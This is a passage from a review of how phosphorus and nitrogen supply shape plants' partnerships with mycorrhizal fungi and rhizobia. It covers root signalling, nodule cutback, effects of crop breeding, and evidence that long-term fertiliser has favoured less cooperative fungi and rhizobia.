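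Das and colleagues also grew rice to maturity in soil from a paddy field. Without phosphorus fertiliser, the fungus increased grain weight and the number of filled grains in ordinary rice but not in the mutants. With fertiliser, it made no difference to either measure in ordinary rice, although each treatment had only three to five plants, so a small harmful effect could have gone unnoticed.

The switch varies between plant species. Rice and tomato plants without certain SPX genes carry more fungus, as the sequence above predicts, but Schmidt and colleagues report that losing SPX genes reduces colonisation in *Medicago*. Das and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that two of *Medicago*'s SPX proteins promote strigolactone production and seem to speed up the breakdown of arbuscules, the branched structures inside root cells where plant and fungus exchange nutrients. PHR is a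 well-supported link between phosphate and colonisation, but the role of SPX in one species does not reliably predict its role in another.

### The stage at which high phosphate acts

High phosphate could reduce colonisation by affecting the fungus, the substances that roots release, or the root itself. To separate these possibilities, Balzergue and colleagues treated fungal spores with liquid in which the roots of low-phosphate or high-phosphate plants had stood. They then placed the spores against the roots of other seedlings raised for ten days on low or high phosphate.

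After five days together, the fungus had readily colonised low-phosphate seedlings but rarely colonised high-phosphate ones, whether its spores had been in liquid from low- or high-phosphate plants. Phosphate therefore acted mainly on the root. A shortage of strigolactone in the soil cannot be the whole explanation, because spores that had received the root's normal signals still rarely entered high-phosphate roots.

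The high-phosphate roots may not have detected the fungus. To test this, the researchers looked at calcium spiking, one of the earliest responses to fungal signals, in which the calcium concentration in root cell nuclei repeatedly rises and falls. They used roots with a fluorescent protein that shows these changes, and applied either a purified fungal signal or the mixture that germinating spores release.

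| Roots and signal | Nuclei that responded, low phosphate | Nuclei that responded, high phosphate | Spikes in 30 minutes, low phosphate | Spikes in 30 minutes, high phosphate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root cultures, purified signal | 77% | 78% | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Whole plants, purified signal | 83% | 94% | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Root cultures, spore substances | 96% | 97% | 5.5 | 5.1 |

None of the differences between low and high phosphate was statistically significant. The experiment used only three to eight roots per treatment and the spiking was very irregular, so it could have missed a modest difference, but high phosphate clearly did not eliminate the response.

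High phosphate did reduce attachment. Before it enters a root, the fungus forms a pad on the surface. In equal amounts of root, the researchers counted 13 pads at low phosphate and 2 at high phosphate. Root cells beneath the pads had similar calcium spiking at both levels, and in the whole plants, the few fungi that got in at high phosphate formed normal arbuscules. High phosphate therefore seems to act mainly before the fungus attaches, without preventing the root from detecting it.

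This doesn't fit easily with the rice results. In rice, PHR2 switches on genes for receptors that detect fungal signals, so a root with less active PHR should detect the fungus less well. Perhaps *Medicago* makes enough of these receptors even at high phosphate, or the two species differ.

### Nitrogen and nodules

Legumes cut back on rhizobia when the soil contains plenty of nitrate, the form of nitrogen most often available there. Fewer new nodules form, and existing ones fix nitrogen more slowly. Legumes limit nodule numbers partly through autoregulation, in which small proteins travel from the root to the shoot, and the shoot signals back to stop more nodules from forming. In the legume *Lotus japonicus*, nitrate can switch on a gene for one of these proteins.

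In *Legumes Modulate Allocation to Rhizobial Nitrogen Fixation*, Friel and Friesen (2019) measured how much *Medicago truncatula* cuts back on rhizobia. They grew it with and without one strain of rhizobia, at a low nitrogen concentration or ten times that concentration, and in shade or twice as much light. They varied light because it determines how much carbon the plant has to give the bacteria. Each treatment had 8 to 11 plants, which they harvested after four weeks.

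High nitrogen reduced the number of nodules by 77% and their total weight by 95%, so the average nodule weighed nearly 80% less (5% of the weight spread over 23% of the nodules). The experiment did not measure how much nitrogen the nodules fixed.

When nitrogen was scarce, doubling the light doubled the total weight of nodules, but much of this increase came from the plants having larger roots. Relative to root weight, nodule weight rose by only 16%. When nitrogen was plentiful, extra light made no significant difference to nodule weight. So the plants put additional carbon into the bacteria when they needed nitrogen from them, but not when they could get it from the soil.

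Rhizobia increased shoot weight by 135% at low nitrogen but had no significant effect at high nitrogen. Friel and Friesen conclude that legumes prevent the partnership from becoming parasitic by cutting back on rhizobia, even in shade with plenty of nitrogen, where one would most expect the partnership to harm the plant. The results support this for young plants with a strain that helps them when nitrogen is scarce. They provide less evidence about strains that fix little nitrogen, or about seed production. The evidence on light is weaker than the evidence on nitrogen. Even the brighter treatment had only about a fifth of full sunlight, and each light level had its own rack, so other differences between the racks could have affected the results.

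Phosphorus shortage has opposite effects on a legume's two partnerships. It promotes colonisation by fungi, but Schmidt and colleagues report that it reduces the number of nodules and their capacity to fix nitrogen by more than half in several species. PHR appears to be involved in both effects. In soybean and common bean, it seems to activate the autoregulation that limits nodules. The opposite effects make sense for the plant, because rhizobia use a lot of phosphorus while the fungi supply it.

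### Why plants keep partners they do not need

Plants can shut out almost all the fungus, yet well-fed citrus trees go on carrying a fungus that slows their growth. One reason may be that plants control the fungus according to the phosphate in their tissues, which is an imperfect guide to how much they need it. In Balzergue and colleagues' experiment, plants grown with high phosphate had much more of it in their leaves but weighed no more than the low-phosphate plants, so something else, perhaps light, was limiting growth. The low-phosphate plants let in a great deal of fungus even though more phosphorus would hardly have helped them grow.

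A plant might have all the phosphorus it can use for growth, but not enough in its tissues to exclude the fungus. This could explain some partnerships in which the plant loses more than it gains. The amount of phosphate needed to exclude the fungus varies between species. Balzergue and colleagues note that 0.75 millimoles per litre almost completely stopped colonisation in pea, while petunia required 10. In *Medicago*, concentrations of 1 to 1.3 had only a moderate effect. A fertiliser dose that ends one species' need for the fungus may therefore leave most of the fungus in place.

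When Balzergue and colleagues raised seedlings at low phosphate and switched them to high phosphate on the day they were exposed to the fungus, colonisation after five days was as high as in seedlings kept at low phosphate. Fungi may therefore keep colonising a crop that starts out short of phosphorus for some days after a farmer fertilises it. Plants can also cut back an established partnership, but researchers disagree about how much of the control happens at that stage.

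A plant with enough phosphorus may still need the fungus for another nutrient. Nguyen and colleagues found that *Medicago* plants without added zinc grew larger with the fungus than without it at every phosphorus level tested. *Phosphorus and Nitrogen Regulate Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis in Petunia hybrida* reports that high phosphate strongly suppressed colonisation when the plants received a full set of other nutrients. Leaving out nitrate largely removed this suppression, and leaving out sulphur, potassium, calcium or iron weakened it somewhat. The paper suggests that petunias promote the symbiosis when either phosphorus or nitrogen is scarce.

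In petunia, a lack of nitrate favours the fungus. This would help the plant if the fungus then supplied the missing nitrogen, but the fungus may itself be short of nitrogen and could make the plant's shortage worse. Nitrogen also doesn't always affect the plant's controls in the same direction. Schmidt and colleagues describe how plentiful nitrate in rice causes the breakdown of an SPX protein, which frees PHR2. High nitrate should then strengthen the rice plant's response to phosphorus shortage.

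Keeping some fungus may also be worth a small loss. Balzergue and colleagues point out that excluding it deprives the plant of other benefits, such as better water uptake and resistance to disease. Rich soil may also run short of phosphorus later in the season, and an established fungus can then supply it sooner than one that has yet to colonise the roots. Partial colonisation could therefore be better for the plant over its lifetime even when it lowers growth in a short experiment, but none of these experiments tested that.

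Calling the cutback in nodules "incomplete" can be misleading. Friel and Friesen's plants kept nearly a quarter of their nodules at high nitrogen, but withdrew most of the resources they had been putting into building them. Visual counts of the fungus in citrus roots may have missed a similar decline. Counting nodules or colonised root samples can therefore overstate the resources a plant puts into a partnership.

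### Crops bred in fertile soil

The responses described so far happen within a plant's lifetime and reverse when nutrients run short, but breeding could change the responses themselves. If breeders select the best plants from well-fertilised fields, a plant that manages its fungi and bacteria badly is at little disadvantage, so its genes can spread.

Legumes can impose losses, called sanctions, on rhizobia that contribute too little. Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, demonstrated this in soybeans by replacing the air around nodules with argon and oxygen. Without nitrogen to fix, a normally helpful strain could not contribute, and the plants penalised it. Simonsen and Stinchcombe (2014), in *Standing genetic variation in host preference for mutualist microbial symbionts*, found that a legume's preference for helpful over exploitative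 rhizobia was partly heritable, so selection could strengthen or weaken it.

In *Human selection and the relaxation of legume defences against ineffective rhizobia*, Kiers, Hutton and Denison (2007) looked for such a change in soybeans. They compared six varieties from 60 years of breeding, giving the plants a mixture of strains that fixed nitrogen well and strains that did not. According to *Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions*, a 2015 review, the newer varieties produced less seed than the older ones and fell further short of the yield they could have reached with good partners. The second comparison allows for differences in how much each variety can yield. All the varieties met the same strains, so evolution of the bacteria cannot explain the result.

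The study is good evidence that these newer varieties coped worse with a mixture of partners, but weaker evidence of the cause. Six varieties are a small sample, and breeders changed many other traits over those 60 years. It's also impossible to tell from seed yield alone whether the newer plants let in more of the poor strains or penalised them less afterwards. Kiers, Hutton and Denison wrote only that breeding in nitrogen-rich soil "may have" altered the plants' defences.

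Studies of other legumes differ on whether crops have become more selective about their rhizobia. *Advancing Grain Legumes Domestication and Evolution Studies with Genomics* cites a test of 80 rhizobial isolates, in which 34% could form nodules on cultivated legumes and 89% on wild ones, which suggests that crops accept fewer partners. But *Influence of organic plant breeding on the rhizosphere microbiome of common bean* describes modern beans as less selective than before, forming nodules with bacteria that cannot fix nitrogen for them. A few snap bean varieties form no nodules. Accepting fewer strains could be a handicap or a sign of better selection, depending on which strains the plant rejects, so the number of compatible strains is a poor measure of how well a crop manages its partners.

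Martín-Robles and colleagues (2018) made the broadest comparison for mycorrhizal fungi in *Impacts of domestication on the arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis of 27 crop species*. They grew 27 crops and their wild progenitors with and without the fungi, and tested 14 of these pairs at low and high phosphorus. On average, the wild plants benefited from the fungi at both levels, while the crops benefited only when phosphorus was scarce. Individual crops varied widely in the size and direction of the change.

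On average, fertilised crops had lost a benefit from the fungi that their wild relatives still had, but the fungi did not harm them. This result doesn't show that breeding with fertiliser caused the loss, because wild plants and modern crops differ by the whole history of domestication, which for many crops began thousands of years before manufactured fertiliser. During domestication, farmers also selected for larger seeds, faster growth and other traits that could change how a plant responds to fungi.

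*Domestication-driven changes in plant traits* found more mycorrhizal fungi around the roots of early domesticated wheat than around those of its wild ancestor, but fewer around modern varieties than around early domesticated ones. The paper suggests that the move to chemical fertilisers might have caused the later decline, but modern breeding changed much else about wheat during the same period. The amount of fungus around the roots also doesn't show how much the plants benefited from it.

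Other comparisons found little effect of domestication. *Root microbes can improve plant tolerance to insect damage*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that helpful root microbes benefited cultivated and uncultivated plants equally when insects were feeding on the plants. Nearly half of its 77 observations of crops came from rice and maize, so it provides little evidence about legumes. *Root traits correlate with crop rhizosphere microbiome diversity independent of legume relatedness*, a 2026 study, compared chickpea, soybean and pea with their wild relatives. Domestication explained 10% of the variation in bacteria around the roots and 3% in fungi, while plant species explained 33% and 40%. But these figures describe only which microbes are present, and a plant could have much the same microbes as its ancestor and still benefit less from them.

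*The Impacts of Domestication and Breeding on Nitrogen Fixation Symbiosis in Legumes* proposes that where crops do manage partners worse, the cause could be either relaxed selection in nitrogen-rich soil or trade-offs with traits that breeders wanted. For example, a gene that improves disease resistance might also make a plant less able to work with helpful bacteria. In that case, crops would have lost some of the ability even if breeders had never used fertiliser.

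To separate these causes, breeders would have to divide one starting population between fertilised and unfertilised fields and select for yield in both over many generations. They could test the resulting lines with the same mixture of partners in the same soil. If only the lines from fertilised fields had become worse at managing partners, fertiliser would be the likely cause. The soybean and 27-crop studies instead compared existing plants, so the role of fertilised breeding conditions is plausible but unproven.

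## Whether fertilised soil ends up with worse fungal partners

Breeding in fertile soil may have made some crops worse at managing their partners, and fertiliser could also make the partners worse. Johnson (1993) raised this possibility for mycorrhizal fungi in *Can fertilization of soil select less mutualistic mycorrhizae?* Well-nourished plants supply less carbon, so the fungi that persist may be ones that take carbon aggressively and return little. Unlike harm from an unchanged fungus, this harm could continue after the farmer stopped fertilising, at least until better fungi returned.

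The hypothesis assumes that helpful fungi are weaker competitors than unhelpful ones. This is plausible because collecting phosphorus and delivering it to a plant uses some of a fungus's resources. Bever (2007), in *Movement of arbuscular mycorrhizae along the mutualism-parasitism continuum*, reported that the benefit plants got from their fungal community fell over time, and inferred that the fungi that most promote plant growth are the weakest competitors. He also used labelled carbon to show that plants can send more carbon to the better fungus. This preference can keep the partnership from deteriorating if the root system has enough spatial structure, presumably because a plant cannot feed one fungus without feeding another on the same piece of root. Fertiliser might weaken this protection, because a fertilised plant that gives its fungi little carbon has less to direct towards the better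 ones.

### Fungi from fertilised and unfertilised prairie

Johnson (1993) found that fungi from fertilised soil were worse partners for a native prairie grass than fungi from unfertilised soil. Corkidi and colleagues (2002) and Sigüenza and colleagues (2006) found similar effects in semi-arid grassland and in shrubland. Johnson, Rowland and colleagues (2008) cite all three results in *Plant winners and losers during grassland N-eutrophication differ in biomass allocation* and describe a new test at two prairies. The fertilised plots had received nitrogen and phosphorus for 9 years at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, and nitrogen for 11 years at Konza Prairie in Kansas.

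The researchers chose two grasses from each site, one that had declined because of fertiliser and one that had become dominant in its place. Big bluestem (*Andropogon gerardii*) had declined at both sites. Quackgrass had replaced it at Cedar Creek, and switchgrass had replaced it at Konza.

The pots held sand and sterilised soil from unfertilised ground. Some then received 30 grams of living soil from fertilised plots and 30 grams of sterilised soil from unfertilised plots. Others received 30 grams of living soil from unfertilised plots and 30 grams of sterilised soil from fertilised plots, so both treatments added the same nutrients but different living organisms. A third group received only sterilised soil. Half the pots in each group also got extra nitrogen. The experiment used 480 plants, half of them harvested after 6 weeks and half after 12.

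| Site | Grass | Change in fertilised plots | Growth with fungi from fertilised plots, compared with fungi from unfertilised plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Creek | Big bluestem | Declined | Worse |
| Cedar Creek | Quackgrass | Spread | No difference |
| Konza | Big bluestem | Declined | Not significantly worse |
| Konza | Switchgrass | Spread | Worse |

Fungi from fertilised plots were worse partners for two of the four grasses. At Cedar Creek, the amount of fungus probably doesn't explain this, because colonisation did not depend on which plots the soil came from. In switchgrass at Konza, fungi from fertilised plots had colonised more of the root by 6 weeks but formed fewer arbuscules, the structures that exchange nutrients, by 12 weeks. This pattern might indicate a fungus that takes more than it returns, but the experiment did not measure how much carbon and phosphorus the partners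 exchanged.

Johnson and colleagues asked whether changes in the fungi help explain why some grasses spread in fertilised prairie and others decline. Switchgrass took over the fertilised plots at Konza but grew worse with fungi from those plots, which counts against that explanation. The result does support the 1993 hypothesis that fertilised soil ends up with worse partners, and it makes it less likely that the fungi in fertilised plots had come to suit whichever grass dominated there.

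The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of fungal quality. First, the living soil also contained bacteria and other organisms that fertiliser had probably changed. The researchers gave every pot the same filtered wash of soil microbes, which would have reduced these differences but not removed them. Second, they pooled soil from the ten fertilised plots at each site into one batch, and did the same with the unfertilised plots. The ten pots per treatment therefore show how consistently plants responded to a batch of soil, but not how consistently fertilised plots differed from unfertilised ones.

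### Nitrogen can make the fungi more useful

At both prairies, the plants' growth response to the fungi was generally more positive when the plants received extra nitrogen. Johnson and colleagues expected this in phosphorus-poor soil, where nitrogen can raise the plant's need for the fungi. The 1993 hypothesis should therefore apply only where fertiliser lowers that need. Where fertiliser raises it, the plant should supply more carbon, and helpful fungi should be under less pressure.

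The big bluestem results fit this account. Big bluestem grew worse with fungi from fertilised plots only at Cedar Creek, where the soil was already rich in phosphorus (about 40 milligrams of available phosphorus per kilogram, compared with 11 at Konza) and the fertiliser added more. The switchgrass result does not fit, because Konza's soil was poor in phosphorus and the fertiliser there contained only nitrogen.

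Colonisation also departed from the prediction that extra nitrogen would lower it in phosphorus-rich soil and raise it in phosphorus-poor soil. After 12 weeks, extra nitrogen had increased colonisation of big bluestem in the phosphorus-rich Cedar Creek soil and reduced arbuscules in switchgrass in the phosphorus-poor Konza soil.

Competition for nitrogen may explain why the extra nitrogen helped even at Cedar Creek. In *Plant–fungus competition for nitrogen erases mycorrhizal growth benefits of Andropogon gerardii*, the fungus *Rhizophagus irregularis* had no significant effect on unfertilised big bluestem but markedly increased its growth after fertilisation. The paper attributes the missing benefit to competition between plant and fungus when nitrogen is short. Adding nitrogen could ease this competition even if the plant already has enough phosphorus. This is consistent with the work of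 Johnson and colleagues on the law of the minimum, which found that the fungi in their prairies could relieve a shortage of phosphorus but not of nitrogen.

Natural differences in soil are another way to test whether phosphorus-rich conditions produce worse fungi. Johnson, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *Resource limitation is a driver of local adaptation in mycorrhizal symbioses*, took big bluestem, soil and fungi from three prairies and grew the plants in every combination of soil and fungi. The prairies were Cedar Creek, Konza and Fermi, a restored prairie in Illinois. Plants formed more arbuscules in their home soil with their home fungi than in other combinations. Fungi also produced more threads in their home soil, whichever plants they lived with.

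Johnson and colleagues found that local combinations of plants, fungi and soil were more mutualistic than new ones at the two phosphorus-limited sites, and less parasitic than new ones at Cedar Creek, the nitrogen-limited site. So Cedar Creek's phosphorus-rich soil had not left the local grass with especially harmful fungi. The partnership can be less favourable there because of the soil, even if the local fungi are the best available partners.

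The 1993 hypothesis may still hold for farms. Big bluestem and its fungi have had a long time to adapt to each other in Cedar Creek's natural soil, whereas a farmer can change the soil's fertility within years and replace the plants every season. Local fungi are also not always the better partners. *Patterns of diversity and adaptation in Glomeromycota from three prairie grasslands* (Ji, Gehring and colleagues, 2013) notes that plants vary a great deal in how they respond to local and foreign fungi, and cites Klironomos (2003), who found that both strongly beneficial and strongly harmful effects were more common between local partners.

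### Three long fertiliser trials in China

Researchers at three Chinese farm trials used DNA sequencing to identify the fungi present after decades of fertiliser use. They grouped similar sequences into types and treated each type as roughly one species.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Differential responses of arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal communities to mineral and organic fertilization*, sampled soil from a maize trial in Jiangxi that had run for 28 years. Plots with chemical fertiliser had fewer fungal types than unfertilised plots. At double the standard fertiliser rate, one major group of fungi, the Glomerales, had become less common relative to another, the Paraglomerales. Plots with pig manure were about as diverse as unfertilised ones.

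The amount of phosphorus added cannot explain this difference between manure and chemical fertiliser. The manure supplied about 46 kilograms of phosphorus per hectare each year, estimated from its reported water and phosphorus content, while the double rate of chemical fertiliser supplied 26. Soil acidity is another possible cause, because chemical fertiliser made the soil more acidic and manure made it less so.

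The 37-year trial in Harbin helps separate acidity from phosphorus. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of 37 Years of Nitrogen and Phosphorus Fertilization*, studied soil from around wheat roots in a field that rotated wheat, maize and soybean:

| Fertiliser | Soil pH | Available phosphorus (mg/kg) | Change in fungal richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.81 | 10 | – |
| Low nitrogen | 6.29 | 8 | Not significant |
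| Low nitrogen and phosphorus | 6.11 | 52 | −17% |
| High nitrogen | 5.72 | 16 | Not significant |
| High nitrogen and phosphorus | 5.45 | 136 | −20% |

Estimated richness, the number of fungal types, fell only where the fertiliser contained phosphorus. Soil given high nitrogen alone was more acidic than soil given low nitrogen and phosphorus, but did not lose a significant number of types. Acidity is therefore a poor explanation for the loss in Harbin, though it may matter in Jiangxi. Nitrogen alone did change the mix of fungi.

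In *Responses of Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Fungi Diversity and Community to 41-Year Rotation Fertilization* (2021), Zhang, Luo and colleagues also examined the roots of maize seedlings at Shenyang. Fungi had colonised 4% of the roots in unfertilised plots, 17% with nitrogen and 42% with nitrogen and phosphorus. If the better-supplied plants had been shutting out their fungi, colonisation would have fallen. The unfertilised soil was very poor, with 1.2 milligrams of available phosphorus per kilogram, and its seedlings weighed about a seventh as much as those given both nutrients. Such small plants may have had little carbon to give a fungus. Adding phosphorus to very poor soil can therefore strengthen the partnership before further additions weaken it.

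In Shenyang, unlike in Jiangxi, soil in plots with manure had lower fungal diversity than soil in the other plots. But the estimated number of fungal types in the roots did not differ between treatments, so the fungi a plant carries do not necessarily change as much as those in the soil.

The sequencing shows that long-term fertiliser can change which fungi are present, depending on the nutrient and the site. It doesn't show whether the new fungi are better or worse partners. Liu and colleagues suggest that chemical fertiliser may have reduced the maize plants' reliance on the fungi, but they infer this from diversity and soil nutrients. A community with fewer types of fungi could help maize more if the types it lost were poor partners. Researchers also can't just look up how well the new fungi serve their hosts. In Harbin, for example, 35% to 54% of the sequences matched no known family.

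Measuring partner quality at these sites would require inoculation tests like those on the prairie grasses. The tests would need to cover both low and high phosphorus, because fungi that perform equally well in poor soil may differ in how much they reduce plant growth in rich soil.

### Replacement or evolution

Fungi from fertilised soil could be worse partners because less helpful species replaced better ones, or because a species evolved to give less. The mix of fungi changed in the Chinese trials, and earlier surveys found different fungal communities in the fertilised and unfertilised plots at Cedar Creek and Konza. The inoculation tests there suggest that the community as a whole can become a worse partner, at least for some grasses. None of these studies shows that a fungal species evolved to give less.

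Such evolution is possible because fungi of the same species can differ genetically in ways that affect how they function. Ji and colleagues looked for signs of adaptation within a species by growing big bluestem from Fermi with each combination of soil and fungi from the three prairies. They used three pots per combination and sequenced the fungi in the roots.

One type of fungus from the genus *Gigaspora* dominated the roots of plants grown with fungi from Cedar Creek or Konza, and in soils from those two prairies, five genetic variants of this type were almost the only fungi in the roots. The home fungi often grew best and benefited the plant most, so Ji and colleagues conclude that variants within the type had adapted to their local soils.

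This is evidence of differences within what may be a single species, but not of evolution caused by fertiliser. The two prairies differ in acidity, texture and nitrogen as well as phosphorus, and the comparison is based on only 12 pots. The fungi were also added in living soil, so other organisms could have contributed to the differences in plant growth. The adaptation Ji and colleagues describe made the fungi better partners at home, whereas under the 1993 hypothesis fertilised soil should make them worse.

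A direct test would take samples of one fungal species from fertilised and unfertilised plots and compare them on the same host. Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi cannot live without a plant, so researchers would first have to raise all the samples on living roots. Researchers have made this kind of comparison with rhizobia from a long-running fertiliser experiment in Michigan.

In a more recent pot experiment, reported in *Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi suppress ammonia-oxidizing bacteria but not archaea across agricultural soils*, fungi had to grow through fine nylon mesh to reach big bluestem roots. Fungi from cropland generally did this better than fungi from grassland. This suggests that farming favours fungi that colonise roots quickly. In citrus, such fungi also reduced growth most when phosphorus was plentiful. But cropland differs from grassland in more than fertiliser. Ploughing, for example,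 could favour fungi that regrow well from broken threads.

In *Soil Phosphorus Conditions Drives Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Fungal Community Differentiation*, Su, Ma and colleagues (2026) used sequencing to survey the fungi around an invasive grass at a phosphorus-rich and a phosphorus-poor site in northern China, then grew the grass in pots with two fungal species. A pot experiment like this can show whether replacing one species with the other would help or harm the grass, but not whether either species has evolved.

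## Rhizobia after 22 years of nitrogen fertiliser in Michigan

Rhizobia can grow on a laboratory plate without a plant, so they are easier to test for evolution than mycorrhizal fungi are. In *Long-term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less-cooperative mutualists*, Weese, Heath and colleagues (2015) tested rhizobia from the Kellogg Biological Station, a research site in Michigan. Strains from plots fertilised with nitrogen for about two decades were worse partners for clover than strains from adjacent unfertilised plots.

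### The plots and the greenhouse test

The site has six pairs of plots, each 5 metres by 5, in untilled old fields. Since the late 1980s, researchers have given one plot in each pair 123 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year and left the other unfertilised. Lau, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Contemporary evolution rivals the effects of rhizobium presence*, describe how the team obtained the strains:

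1. They took soil from every plot and added it to seedlings of red, white and alsike clover in a greenhouse. These are the main legumes at the site, and the only ones that still grow reliably in both kinds of plot.
2. They collected the nodules that formed, sterilised the outside, crushed them and spread the contents on agar plates.
3. They moved the bacteria to fresh plates repeatedly until they had single colonies.

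This gave 63 strains, 28 from fertilised plots and 35 from unfertilised ones. (Weese and colleagues report that the plots were fertilised for 22 years. Lau and colleagues, who used some of the same strains, report 20.) The team then grew the three clovers with one strain at a time. Depending on the species, clover with strains from fertilised plots produced 17–30% less biomass than clover with strains from unfertilised plots. It also had less chlorophyll, which suggests it received less nitrogen.

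In a 2011 conference talk, *Long-term nitrogen addition alters the ecology and evolution of legume-rhizobium resource mutualisms*, Lau, Weese and Heath reported an earlier experiment in which clover given whole soil from fertilised plots produced less than half the biomass of clover given soil from unfertilised plots. The clover given unfertilised soil also formed 5 to 10 times as many nodules. But the fertilised soil might have held fewer rhizobia, each as good as before, so the team needed pure strains to rule this out. When the researchers gave every plant the same density of cells from pure cultures, plants with strains from fertilised plots were still smaller.

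The second result suggests a heritable difference in the bacteria. The plants no longer differed in soil, number of rhizobia or the other microbes they received, and any lingering effect of the fertilised soil on the strains should have faded while they grew in identical culture. With six pairs of plots, the fertilised ones are also unlikely to have held poor rhizobia from the start by chance.

Every strain had entered a clover nodule and could grow on agar, so the strains are not a random sample of the rhizobia in the soil. But strains from both kinds of plot went through the same steps, so this selection should not have created the difference between the two groups.

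### A change in the symbiosis plasmid

The difference could still have come from one species of rhizobium replacing another. A University of Illinois news release, *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms*, reports that the same families of rhizobia were present in both kinds of plot. In *Plasmid transmission dynamics and evolution of partner quality in a natural population*, Vereau Gorbitz, Schwarz and colleagues (2025) classified 62 of the strains more precisely by sequencing their complete genomes, and 56 belonged to a single species-like group.

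Rhizobia have a chromosome and several plasmids, smaller pieces of DNA that one bacterium can pass to another. In these strains, one plasmid, called the symbiosis plasmid, carries the genes for forming nodules and fixing nitrogen. Klinger, Lau and Heath (2016), in *Ecological genomics of mutualism decline in nitrogen-fixing bacteria*, found that strains from fertilised and unfertilised plots differed at symbiosis genes but had exchanged DNA freely across the rest of the genome. This pattern suggests that nitrogen had changed which symbiosis genes selection favoured. If one lineage had instead taken over the fertilised plots, its members should have differed from the other strains across the whole genome.

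Vereau Gorbitz and colleagues confirmed that the change is on the plasmid, not the chromosome, but corrected two details. Klinger and colleagues had assumed that the Michigan strains carry their symbiosis genes on the largest plasmid, as the reference strain does. Most of the Michigan strains carry them on the smallest of four main plasmids. The whole plasmid also differs between the two kinds of plot, not just the region with the symbiosis genes.

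The symbiosis plasmid comes in several types. Types A and B occurred mostly in good partners from unfertilised plots, and type C occurred mostly in poor partners from fertilised plots. Strains with similar symbiosis plasmids were similar in partner quality, whereas similarity in the chromosome or the other plasmids did not predict similar quality. The difference in plasmid types between fertilised and unfertilised plots was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04).

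Type C plasmids also vary more among themselves than type A or B plasmids do. Vereau Gorbitz and colleagues suggest that selection may have kept the better plasmids uniform in unfertilised plots, and that this selection may have weakened in fertilised ones. That much variation is unlikely to have arisen in two decades, so an existing inferior plasmid probably became more common after fertilising began. This is evolution within the population, but it also resembles a very small-scale change of partner, because a bacterium can keep its chromosome and acquire a different set of symbiosis genes as a block.

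It is less clear which gene makes type C a poor partner. *Decoupled genomic elements and the evolution of partner quality in nitrogen‐fixing rhizobia* (Gordon, Klinger and colleagues, 2016) compared four short stretches of DNA. Only *nifD*, which codes for part of the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, accounted for much of the variation in partner quality. This would make sense if the poor strains form nodules normally but fix less nitrogen in them. However, the stretch of *nifD* had only 16 informative positions, and if the whole plasmid differs, *nifD* may only mark a change elsewhere on it.

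Four of the 62 strains had no symbiosis plasmid. Unsurprisingly, Weese and colleagues had rated three of them as poor partners, but it is odd that strains without the plasmid came from nodules. They may have shared a nodule with a working strain or lost the plasmid in the laboratory. Laboratory losses could have distorted the comparison if they were more common in strains from one kind of plot.

### Rarer partners as well as worse ones

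A later experiment makes it unlikely that laboratory losses explain the result. In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) used soil collected from the 12 plots in 2022, after 33 years of fertiliser. They added small amounts of it to 288 seedlings of white and alsike clover, then sequenced DNA directly from the nodules without culturing the bacteria. A marker for the type C plasmid was more than 28 times as common in nodules from seedlings given fertilised soil.

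Clover given soil from the fertilised plots produced 55% less biomass than clover given soil from the unfertilised plots. This was only partly because the strains were worse. The share of the wider bacterial group made up by clover's main partner was also about a third as large in the fertilised plots as in the unfertilised ones, and clover was less likely to form nodules where this partner was rarer. Other *Rhizobium* types had become more common in the soil, but most were scarce in nodules, so clover had not simply switched to a new partner.

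Bedwell and colleagues conclude that rarer partners and worse partners each accounted for roughly half of the lost benefit, but their statistical model estimates this split imprecisely. In the model, the effect on plant weight was 0.44 standard deviations for the abundance of the main partner and 0.25 for the type C plasmid. These effects did not differ significantly (P = 0.33), but the plasmid's effect was itself not significant (P = 0.07).

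The older figures suggest that the scarcity of good partners may matter more than the worse strains. If worse strains alone reduce growth to 70–83% of normal, something else must reduce it to about 54–64% of that level to produce the 45% that Bedwell and colleagues measured. This is a rough check, because the experiments used different samples and methods, and the whole soil contained other organisms that could have affected growth.

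### Cases in which quality did not decline

Fertiliser does not always produce worse rhizobia. *Short-term fertilizer application alters phenotypic traits of symbiotic nitrogen fixing bacteria* (Simonsen, Han and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with black medick (*Medicago lupulina*), a small relative of clover, in an old field in Ontario. In spring the researchers spread a complete fertiliser, with phosphorus, potassium and trace nutrients as well as nitrogen, on 8 of 16 small plots. At the end of the summer they collected soil and isolated 191 strains of rhizobia.

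Plants given whole soil from the fertilised plots grew less, as in Michigan. But when the researchers tested the strains one at a time, at equal cell density and without nitrogen, plants with strains from the fertilised plots produced more flowers and fruit.

| Site and fertiliser | Plants given whole soil from fertilised plots | Plants given pure strains from fertilised plots |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, about 20 years of nitrogen | Less than half the biomass | 17–30% less biomass |
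| Michigan, 33 years of nitrogen | 55% less biomass | Not tested |
| Ontario, one season of complete fertiliser | Less biomass | More flowers and fruit |

The Ontario result is not strong (P = 0.04), but the experiment usefully measured reproduction as well as growth. It does not directly contradict the Michigan result, because the experiments differed in length of treatment, fertiliser and species. Simonsen and colleagues suggest that added phosphorus can encourage legumes to associate with helpful rhizobia, which nitrogen alone would not do. Anyone who had stopped at their whole-soil test might have concluded that the rhizobia had become worse partners, when the cause probably lay elsewhere in the soil community.

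*How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* cites another negative result, a study by Schmidt, Weese and Lau that found crop management had little effect on how well rhizobia served their hosts. Two of the three also worked on the Michigan clover strains. Crop management changes soil structure and organic matter along with nitrogen, so those changes could have hidden an effect of fertiliser. Lau and colleagues cite Wendlandt and colleagues (2022) as another case in which extra nutrients did not lead to less cooperative rhizobia. The Michigan decline is well supported, but it comes from six pairs of plots at one site. The LTER Network, which connects long-term ecological research sites including this one, reported that Lau and Heath planned to repeat the test at other sites for this reason.

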